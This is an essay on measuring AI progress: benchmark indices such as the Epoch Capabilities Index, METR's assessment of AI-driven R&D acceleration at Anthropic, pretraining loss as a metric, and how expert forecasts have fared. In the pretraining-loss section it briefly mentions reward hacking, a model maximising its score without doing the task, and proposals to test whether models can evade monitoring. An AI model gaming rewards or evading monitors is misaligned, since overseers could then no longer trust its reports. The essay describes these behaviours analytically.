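GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 depends heavily on the value substituted for its score of zero on storing long-term memories. A geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with one millionth of the maximum score. Replacing them with 1% of the maximum instead would raise the mean to about 39, even though nobody can measure a model's memory precisely enough to tell those two values apart.

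Such an average would also produce large jumps. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor that scores 30% on long-term storage and is otherwise identical to GPT-5. The plain mean would rise by only three points, but the geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55. That jump would be real progress if poor memory had been holding back everything else, but it would mainly reflect the formula if most users could manage without long-term storage.

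Fourati also argues that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard set of visual puzzles, where its best version scored about 18%. This is weak support because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human-level ability measure different things, and there is no particular reason they should match.

### When the best score matters more

For some purposes, even a plain average gives too much weight to weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "Pandemic AI" for a system that could engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and note that such systems could arrive before AGI. Such a system would be just as dangerous if it couldn't play chess or remember yesterday's conversation. Averaging its virology score with its other scores would hide the score most relevant to that danger.

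The weakest step may still matter within that one threat, because designing a pathogen and producing it require different abilities. A risk assessor would need to find the weakest step in each dangerous plan and then look at the plan most likely to work.

The best score also matters to a customer who can choose between models. Six models lead at least one of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index. If a company can tell in advance which model will do each job best, it can use that model and get better results than any single model's average suggests.

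### When the weights matter little

The main defence of aggregate indices is that performance on different tasks tends to improve together. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) explains that benchmark scores are highly correlated, even across fields that seem to have little in common. If one model beats another on every test, it will rank higher under any set of positive weights. Such consistent wins are common between models several generations apart, but much less common among the current leaders.

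A claim that progress has sped up needs a stronger condition, based on the ratio of each task's second gain to its first. If the weights are fixed and all gains are positive, the same ratio for the index lies between the lowest and highest task ratios. So whatever the weights, the index shows a speed-up if every task sped up, and if all the task ratios are equal, the index has that ratio too.

In the two-task example, the ratio is 2 for task A and one-third for task B. Depending on the weights, the average can therefore show anything from a doubling of the pace to a drop of two-thirds. Anyone with the individual scores can run this check, although the ratios still depend on the scale used for each task.

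Two tasks can be highly correlated without meeting this condition. Tasks A and B have a correlation of 0.89 across the three dates, mostly because both scores rise. Any two scores that keep rising will be correlated over time, even if one is speeding up while the other slows down. Correlated benchmarks are therefore good evidence that models are improving overall, but much weaker evidence about whether the pace has changed.

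It also matters why the scores move together, and Epoch AI suggests two explanations. AI companies may work on each field separately and make sure that every new model improves in most of them. The correlation could then break down in any field they stop working on, as it seems to have done for chess with GPT-5.5. Alternatively, the scores may reflect a general ability, somewhat like the one IQ tests try to measure in people. An index that captured such an ability would be informative about tasks it doesn't include, perhaps even some that nobody knows how to score.

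## Inferring one general ability from many benchmarks

If benchmark scores reflect a general ability, a statistical model can estimate each AI model's ability from the scores, much as chess rating systems estimate players' strength from game results. Nobody then has to choose weights for the benchmarks by hand.

Psychologists have long inferred a general mental ability from people's scores on many different tests. People who do well on one kind of test, such as vocabulary, tend to do better than average on others, even simple tests of reaction speed, and an IQ score summarises that tendency. Language models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) summarises this pattern with the first principal component of the scores, which is the weighted sum that preserves as much of the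 variation between models as possible. The weights are calculated from the scores rather than based on anyone's opinion about which tasks matter.

The pattern depends on which systems are in the group. Adding Stockfish would weaken it, because Stockfish would come first at chess and score zero on everything else. Lewis, whose criticism of AI progress measures came up at the start, thinks a single scale works for people because human brains are roughly alike, and for language models because they are also roughly alike.

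### How the index joins benchmarks together

The best-known scale of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, sets out the model behind it:

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

- $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$. Each model has one number, whatever the benchmark.
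- $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.
- $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. On a steep benchmark, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot.
- $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%.

If every benchmark had the same slope, this would be the Elo formula in different units, with benchmarks as the opponents.

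Here is an invented example with three models released a year apart. The first is too old for anyone to have tried it on the hard benchmark, and the third is so good that nobody bothered with the easy one:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | – | 0 |
| Second | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Third | – | 73% | 4 |

Suppose both slopes are 1 and the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0. The first model scored 50% on it, so its capability is 0. The second model scored 88%, so its capability is 2, because $\sigma(2)$ is 0.88. The second model scored only 27% on the hard benchmark, and $\sigma(-1)$ is 0.27, so that benchmark's difficulty must be one unit above the model's capability, at 3. The third model scored 73% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is one unit above that difficulty, at 4. The first and third models never took the same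 test, but we can infer that their capabilities are four units apart and that the first would have scored about 5% on the hard benchmark.

Everything here depends on the second model, the only link between the two benchmarks. It also depends on the slope of the hard benchmark, which I set to 1 without any evidence. The same scores give different answers with other slopes:

| Slope of the hard benchmark | Gain in the first year | Gain in the second year |
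|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |

So the speed of progress could have doubled, stayed the same or halved, depending on which slope is right. Testing a second model on both benchmarks would show which. If it scored 95% on the easy benchmark, its capability would be about 3, and it should score about 38%, 50% or 73% on the hard one, depending on the slope. The method therefore needs many models that have been tested on both older and newer benchmarks.

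### What the scores show

The researchers fitted the statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any AI model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Even so, the scores covered only about a fifth of the possible pairings of AI model and benchmark. A program adjusted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty to discourage extreme values.

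The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The researchers therefore gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The zero and unit are the only arbitrary choices in an interval scale, so the ECI is an interval scale if the formula is right.

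GPT-4 scored 1.60 on this scale, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The best available model's score rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). The rise was roughly linear, although the statistical model doesn't use dates. The public index rescales the scores to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so 0.55 units is about 13 points.

A single number per model predicted most scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software fixes, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The researchers treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google were optimising for different things.

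They also compared the scale with METR's time horizons. They used about 60% of the models that had both measures to fit a line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, then tested it on the rest. The correlation was strong ($R^2 = 0.85$), and the fitted relationship was

$$h = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

with $h$ in minutes. GPT-4's 1.60 gives a horizon of about four minutes and GPT-5's 2.65 about three hours. Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median $R^2$ was only 0.62, so combining benchmarks seems to capture something that most of them miss on their own.

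Epoch AI has since used the index to check whether the pace of progress has changed. Its *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, though the estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes this as a 90% acceleration and reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024.

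### Has Anthropic doubled its speed?

The most consequential use of the index so far is METR's report on how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which METR lists as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to internal data for about 11 weeks. The report's central number comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025 the company's models had been gaining points at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to the findings quoted by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.)

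In its more cautious overall judgement, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Epoch AI's index had already sped up by about the start of the comparison period, so if both findings are right, this is a second acceleration.

METR mainly attributes the acceleration to Anthropic's researchers now using AI for much of their work, mostly as an assistant. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's best guess is that this accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, with a lot of uncertainty. If so, the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one instead of 1.9 times.

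Employees' own estimates were far higher. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still spend most of the week waiting for an experiment to finish.

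There are several other possible explanations:

- **More computing power.** This was a natural suspicion when Claude Mythos Preview did unusually well on Anthropic's index. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, pointed out that this was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute. METR later had access to the compute figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration.
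- **A single jump.** Someone looking only at released models could argue that Mythos was a one-off and that the trend then carried on as before. thezvi thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.
- **A slow baseline.** Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like a speed-up.
- **Easy-to-check tasks.** The index consists of well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that messier work may not have sped up as much.

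METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, before AI assistance became as useful as it is now. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, broadly agreed with the report but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and the index is largely private. The version Anthropic used to assess Mythos Preview drew on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, adds that too few scores connect the internal and public data for the two indices to be directly comparable.

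We can't inspect METR's best evidence because it is redacted, but its existence means that METR's conclusion doesn't rest on the index alone. I find the claim that Anthropic has sped up on well-specified tasks fairly convincing. I'm much less confident in the factor of 1.9, because it's a ratio of two slopes and so depends on the index being a true interval scale.

### Lewis's case against the units

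Lewis accepts that the ECI puts models in roughly the right order, but argues that the sizes of the gaps between them come largely from the statistical model and the choice of benchmarks.

It starts with the S-shaped curve. Nothing in the scores shows that going from 50% to 88% on a benchmark is the same improvement as going from 27% to 73%. The curve simply assigns about two units to each. Other curves can fit benchmark data about as well, and they space the models differently. One alternative is $1 - e^{-e^x}$, which approaches 100% faster than it leaves 0%. Here is the three-model example again, with that curve and its mirror image:

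| Curve | Gain in the first year | Gain in the second year | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's curve | 1.99 | 1.99 | None |
| $1 - e^{-e^x}$ | 1.12 | 1.43 | 28% faster |
| Mirror image, $e^{-e^{-x}}$ | 1.69 | 1.43 | 16% slower |

All three curves rank the models in the same order. Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem in practice, because replacing each model's ECI with its rank barely changes the results (a correlation of about 0.97). With real data, having many overlapping benchmarks would also limit how much a different curve could change the scores. But a change of 20% or 30% matters a lot to someone trying to measure an acceleration.

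Lewis is more worried about where the benchmarks come from. People design new benchmarks to separate the models they have now, or expect to have soon. If AI progress were slowing down, designers might respond with tests that pick up finer and finer differences, and scores would keep rising at a healthy rate. The slopes are supposed to correct for this. For two models on the same benchmark, the estimated gap in capability is

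$$C_2 - C_1 = \frac{\sigma^{-1}(s_2) - \sigma^{-1}(s_1)}{\alpha_b}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their scores and $\sigma^{-1}$ turns a score back into a position on the curve. A steeper benchmark gives a smaller gap for the same scores, so the correction works if the slopes are right. That requires every benchmark to follow the same basic curve, merely shifted and stretched, and Lewis doubts that they do. If each benchmark could have a curve of its own, the scores would support only a ranking.

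The slopes show some sign of a problem. Lewis finds that benchmarks from 2024 onwards are about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and about twice as steep without the penalty on extreme values. If twice is correct and recent progress was measured entirely on the newer benchmarks, then, very roughly, recent gains would be a third too large, and Epoch AI's 90% acceleration would shrink to a bit over 40%.

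The subject matter of the benchmarks also changed in 2024. Many new tests of maths, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as reasoning models, which are good at those tasks. If those tests came to define the top of the scale, "general capability" gradually came to mean something closer to "capability at maths and coding". The scores of models strong in those subjects would then rise faster than before, even if average improvement across all subjects hadn't changed.

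Lewis doesn't think the speed-up in METR's time horizon, which Epoch AI might cite in reply, is independent confirmation. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so they share the tilt. The maths is also nearly the same, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability, so a straight line on the capability chart becomes an exponential on the horizon chart. Adding one unit of $C$ in the formula above multiplies the horizon by about 40, wherever you start.

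Lewis suggests that the horizon chart may be exponential mainly because the time people need to solve problems grows explosively as the problems get harder. A PhD student might answer a maths question in an hour that would take another adult months of study, but few of us would call the student hundreds of times better at maths. Treating the horizon itself as capability would also have the strange implication that a single version update, from Claude Opus 4.5 with a horizon of 293 minutes to Opus 4.6 with 719, was a bigger advance than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5.

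### What survives the criticism

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* concedes that a single number can't fully capture a model's abilities, and says the researchers chose one for simplicity. According to Lewis, Epoch AI also accepts in its FAQ that other things we care about may not rise in step with the index, but maintains that the index is linear in capability, or at least in how impressive models are.

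The time horizon is still Epoch AI's better defence, because METR gives its models a common set of tasks, so adding new benchmarks can't distort the trend in quite the way Lewis describes for the ECI. This doesn't resolve the complaint about coding and maths, and Epoch AI would like to add benchmarks from other fields that cover a wide enough range of models.

I think the ranking of models still holds, at least for models that are far apart. The claim that progress on maths and coding sped up around 2024 also holds, though the amount is less certain. But these findings don't justify a precise statement about AI in general, such as "AI is improving 90% faster".

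Lewis's last argument is weaker against forecasts than it first appears. Someone who wants to know when models will complete month-long software tasks doesn't need to know whether capability itself is growing exponentially. They can extend the horizon trend and check the prediction later. The argument does apply when people treat that trend as showing that intelligence is taking off, or treat the ECI's straight line as proof that it isn't.

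The same objections apply to METR's estimate of 1.9. Its 95% interval doesn't obviously account for the choice of curve or the mix of benchmarks. We'd want to know whether the estimate stays about the same with a fixed set of tests, with several different curves, and without the coding tests. Anthropic could run these checks without publishing anything sensitive about how it trains its models.

### A test with prices

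*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how fast AI is getting cheaper, provides an unusually direct test of how much the spacing could change if the ranking stayed the same.

Zhu needed to hold quality constant, because when a company sells a much better model for the same price, a given level of quality becomes cheaper even though no listed price changes. Zhu estimated each model's capability from 4,605 benchmark scores, using a formula similar to the ECI's, and combined the results with 21,024 listed prices. Zhu then used a regression to estimate how prices changed each month for models of equal capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the main version of the index fell by about 40% a year, or 0.51 in logarithms. Following each model's own price instead showed a fall of only 0.07 in logarithms.

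Zhu's capability scale relies on ten older benchmarks to link earlier models to later ones. Six of them showed a pattern that could mean their questions had leaked into training data. When Zhu dropped those six and estimated everything again, the ranking of models was almost identical to the original, with a correlation of 0.998.

The rate of price decline was not. Zhu had three ways of handling the uncertainty in the capability estimates, and they gave these results:

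| Treatment of uncertainty | Reduction in yearly log rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it and use the best estimates | 0.51 | 0.30 to 0.74 |
| Regression calibration, a standard correction | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.59 |
| Plausible values, drawn at random from the likely range | 0.17 | −0.32 to 0.67 |

In the first row, the yearly rate went from about 0.89 to 0.38, which means prices went from falling by 59% a year to falling by 32%. In the third row, which uses the treatment Zhu had chosen in advance, the change could easily be noise, so the result is less clear-cut than the first two rows make it look.

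This effect must have come from uneven changes in the gaps between models, while their order stayed almost the same. Stretching the whole capability scale evenly wouldn't have caused it. If every gap doubled, the regression coefficient would halve, and the two changes would cancel.

In Zhu's case, a measured rate fell by more than half despite a rank correlation of 0.998. Lewis's correlation of 0.97 between index and rank is lower, so it doesn't rule out a similar change in rates measured with the ECI. Zhu's scale isn't the ECI, and a price index isn't a measure of AI progress, but both kinds of measurement depend on the spacing between models, and much of Zhu's benchmark data comes from Epoch AI.

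### Pretraining loss

In late 2026, OpenAI proposed a different single number that avoids the problem of choosing benchmarks. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, before developers refine it. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, argues that AI companies should report this number and use it to agree on limits to development.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. The *pretraining loss* is the average of how surprised the model was by the token that actually came next:

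$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token, and $N$ is the number of tokens in a text that wasn't used for training. A perfect prediction adds nothing to the sum. *Perplexity* is $e^L$, so the two carry the same information. OpenAI's published values, converted into the typical probability for the correct token (a geometric mean, assuming natural logarithms), look like this:

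| Model or stage | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in maths | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Loss has some advantages. It doesn't saturate the way a benchmark does, since GPT-3.5 and the newest models all get usable scores on the same text. Nobody has to decide how much weight to give different tasks, such as writing jokes and playing chess. And as long as the text stays the same, the test can't drift towards whatever the latest models are good at.

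The choice of text still matters. OpenAI's figures measure how well models predict code from its internal codebase. OpenAI acknowledges that this would be a poor guide to GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data.

A model's loss also depends on how the text is divided into tokens. If a model's total surprise over a 1,000-token passage is 900, its loss is 0.90. A newer system with the same total surprise that divides the passage into 900 longer tokens has a loss of 1.00. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change like this between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If it didn't, the chart would understate progress between the two models.

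Some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable even in principle, so the loss has a floor, but no one knows where that floor is either. If it were 0.60, an improvement from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the avoidable loss, but if it were 0.30, the same improvement would remove only 13%. OpenAI expects small reductions to matter more as models approach the floor, so equal reductions in loss wouldn't mean equal gains in ability.

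People have also worked out the link between loss and particular abilities afterwards. OpenAI says it wasn't clear in advance which abilities would appear at which level of loss, and it doesn't know what to expect at a loss of 0.70.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a reply on 4 December 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, describes the main objection: reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss at all. Kaplan compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's index:

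| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

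Kaplan is using one disputed measure to criticise another, but the argument requires only that o3 is better than GPT-4.5 and that the reasoning models are better than GPT-4o. Those are claims about how models rank, which the index measures best.

Kaplan also objects that if loss became a target, developers could manipulate it, as Goodhart's law suggests. They might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximize its score without doing the task. Kaplan would rather combine several checks, including capability indices measured after all training is finished, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the companies.

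OpenAI had already listed the omission of reasoning as a drawback, so the two companies disagree more about how much weight to give loss than about what it measures. Loss looks most useful for tracking one stage of development. thezvi points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which implies that nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training.

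OpenAI's loss then began to fall steeply in 2026. This is some evidence of faster progress that doesn't depend on benchmarks, although the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement. The fall also complicates METR's explanation for the speed-up at Anthropic, because OpenAI attributes its own improvement mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to AI doing the research.

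## How forecasts across many tasks have fared

Researchers have been collecting forecasts about AI on individual tasks since 2016, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to start comparing the forecasts with what happened.

### Dates for 32 tasks

In spring 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey listed 32 tasks and asked when each would be *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Here are eight of them:

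| Task | Median forecast | What happened | Easy to settle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | Not by February 2023 | Yes |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | Mostly |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop worker | 2022 | Not by February 2023 | Mostly |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2022 | Disputed | Yes, with enough games |
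| Write clear Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | By February 2023 | Mostly |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | Unresolved | Partly |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam maths contest | 2050 | 2025 | Yes |
| Routinely come up with and prove theorems fit for top maths journals | 2059 | Disputed | No |

The verdicts for February 2023 are from Levermore (2023), who assessed all 32 tasks. The poker date is for Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player poker. The Putnam date is for DeepSeekMath-V2, which scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best human score was 90. The Putnam result came about 25 years earlier than the median researcher expected, while the Angry Birds task was at least three and a half years late.

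Forecasts about contests with points are the easiest to settle. Forecasts about StarCraft II would be as easy, but DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's top league in 2019 without playing enough games against the very best players to show that it could beat them. A forecast that an AI will write a bestseller can be checked against a bestseller list, though people could argue about how much editing a human may do.

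Feasibility is hard to judge even when the task is clear. Levermore counted only what labs had shown in public, so a task that no leading lab had worked on looks the same as one that was too hard. Leading labs may well not have worked on Angry Birds.

The theorem question has the vaguest wording. AI now proves theorems of that standard, but people can disagree about what counts as "routinely", or whether the AI itself chose the theorem. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a similar problem with a simpler question. In January 2026 its author predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top maths journal that year, later decided that the prediction had clearly failed, and then found the outcome more ambiguous than expected.

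Levermore judged that ten of the 32 tasks had become feasible by February 2023, and estimated that the experts had expected about nine. To score the individual forecasts, Levermore used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability $p_i$ someone gave and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% for everything scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21, or 0.19 in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, another version of the same analysis. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts randomly among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, which suggests that the experts knew something about which tasks would come first.

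The experts may not have known much, though. Someone who gave every task a 31% chance, because ten of 32 is 31%, would also have scored about 0.21. Nobody knew that share in advance, so the experts deserve credit for getting the overall pace about right. Levermore's method rounded their probabilities down, which probably made their forecasts look a little worse than they were.

### All tasks by 2047, all occupations by 2116

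The 2023 edition of the survey had 2,778 respondents and asked about 39 tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) also reports forecasts for all tasks and all occupations. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that, by 2047, unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every *occupation* instead, the 50% date was 2116.

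These dates can't both be right, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. The same gap of more than sixty years had appeared in 2016 and 2022.

Grace and colleagues don't know why people gave later dates for automating all occupations than for automating all tasks, but they suggest several possible causes. Before answering about all occupations, people gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Having a hard-to-automate job in mind may have led them to give later dates. Some may have thought about physical work only when the question mentioned jobs, or about when employers would adopt the machines, although they were instructed not to consider adoption. Also, only the question about tasks included the assumption that science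 would continue without major disruption.

Respondents answered the same question differently depending on how the survey phrased it. Those who named a year by which machines had a 50% chance of doing every task chose one 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years.

Forecasts for the general questions also moved much more than those for the specific ones. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Forecasts for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved one year earlier on average, while the date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier.

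A question about "all tasks" is hard to forecast because the answer depends on the last task to become feasible. People have to guess which task that will be and judge how closely the tasks are linked. Suppose each of ten tasks has a 50% chance of being feasible by 2040. The chance that all ten will be feasible by then is 50% if one breakthrough would solve them all, but about 0.1% if they are independent. Readers can't tell from the ten separate forecasts which case is closer to the truth.

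Forecasts for individual tasks also had large errors. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in maths, such as a Millennium Prize problem. A proof produced with AI settled one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

### A panel that answers again and again

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a newer survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which the same people answer new sets of questions over time. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, and *superforecasters*, who are people with strong records of predicting events in general.

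In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The event happened, so the forecast was right in the sense that it put the probability above 50%. But if the chance was the same each year, the forecast implied only about a 7% chance by November 2026.

AI reached the levels predicted in two other forecasts even sooner. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to reach 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems soon after the survey closed, though the problems change and later sets could be harder.

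In the spring 2026 survey, experts expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also reports forecasts from that survey of when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. The survey defined this as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts gave such agreement an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it happened by then, their median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

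The near-term misses show that the panel has been underestimating progress on the things we can check. They don't prove that 2050 is too late, because the remaining tasks could be much harder.

### Contests on benchmarks

Benchmark contests avoid most of the arguments about wording, since the question is just what the top score will be on a certain date. In August 2021 a research group led by Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. These were the forecasts and results for June 2022:

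| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition maths | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence ranges. Google published the MATH result, from its Minerva model, on the forecast's target date. The best score before that was about 7%, so if Google had waited one more day, the forecast would have been too high. Because benchmark records move in jumps, the accuracy of a forecast for a single date can depend on whether a jump happens just before or just after that date.

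A year later, Steinhardt (2023) compared several groups' forecasts in *AI forecasting two years in*. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. Metaculus, an open forecasting website, did well, as did Steinhardt's own forecasts. AI experts in a separate tournament came next, followed by superforecasters. In their first answers, the superforecasters had been 95% sure that the top MATH score in 2024 would be no higher than 55%, but it reached 69.6% by June 2023.

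This ranking is provisional because the tournament asked about 2024, so Steinhardt compared its forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus instead of with results. Rules about tools also mattered here, since GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH when it could run code, but the contest didn't allow calculators.

The 2025 contest went much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses predictions from 421 people, made around the start of that year:

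| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55%, or 72% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
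| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Forecasters may have improved, but their task was also easier in some ways. OpenAI's o3 had already made the big jump on FrontierMath, and the contest organisers updated the figures they gave forecasters to reflect its results. Forecasting a score of 40% is much easier when the starting score is 24% than when it is 2%.

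Epoch AI found it slightly puzzling that scores on SWE-bench Verified didn't get closer to 90%, and doubted that faulty problems were holding them back. OpenAI later found serious flaws in the benchmark, which makes it more likely that faulty problems were the cause. The forecasters may have misjudged the test rather than the models' coding ability.

Forecasters were furthest off on revenue. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, since the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But revenue then grew almost fivefold, and many forecasters had assumed it would double or triple.

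People who expected machines to outdo humans at everything by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is far away, if they think benchmarks are weak evidence of how close it is. So we can't tell from a good record in these contests whose long-range dates to trust.

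### Guessing what GPT-4 could already do

Nicholas Carlini tested whether people could tell which tasks an existing model could do, which should be easier than forecasting. Visitors to a website gave the probability that GPT-4 could do each of 28 tasks, such as solving a Wordle puzzle, choosing the best chess move and drawing the word "hello" in text characters.

The penalty for each answer was $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the player gave to the actual outcome. Leaving every answer at 50% gives a penalty of 0.69 per task. On Carlini's results page, the average player did worse than that on 26 of the 28 tasks. The exceptions were naming the capital of Paris, which is a trick question, and integrating by parts. The average penalty across all the tasks was about 1.4.

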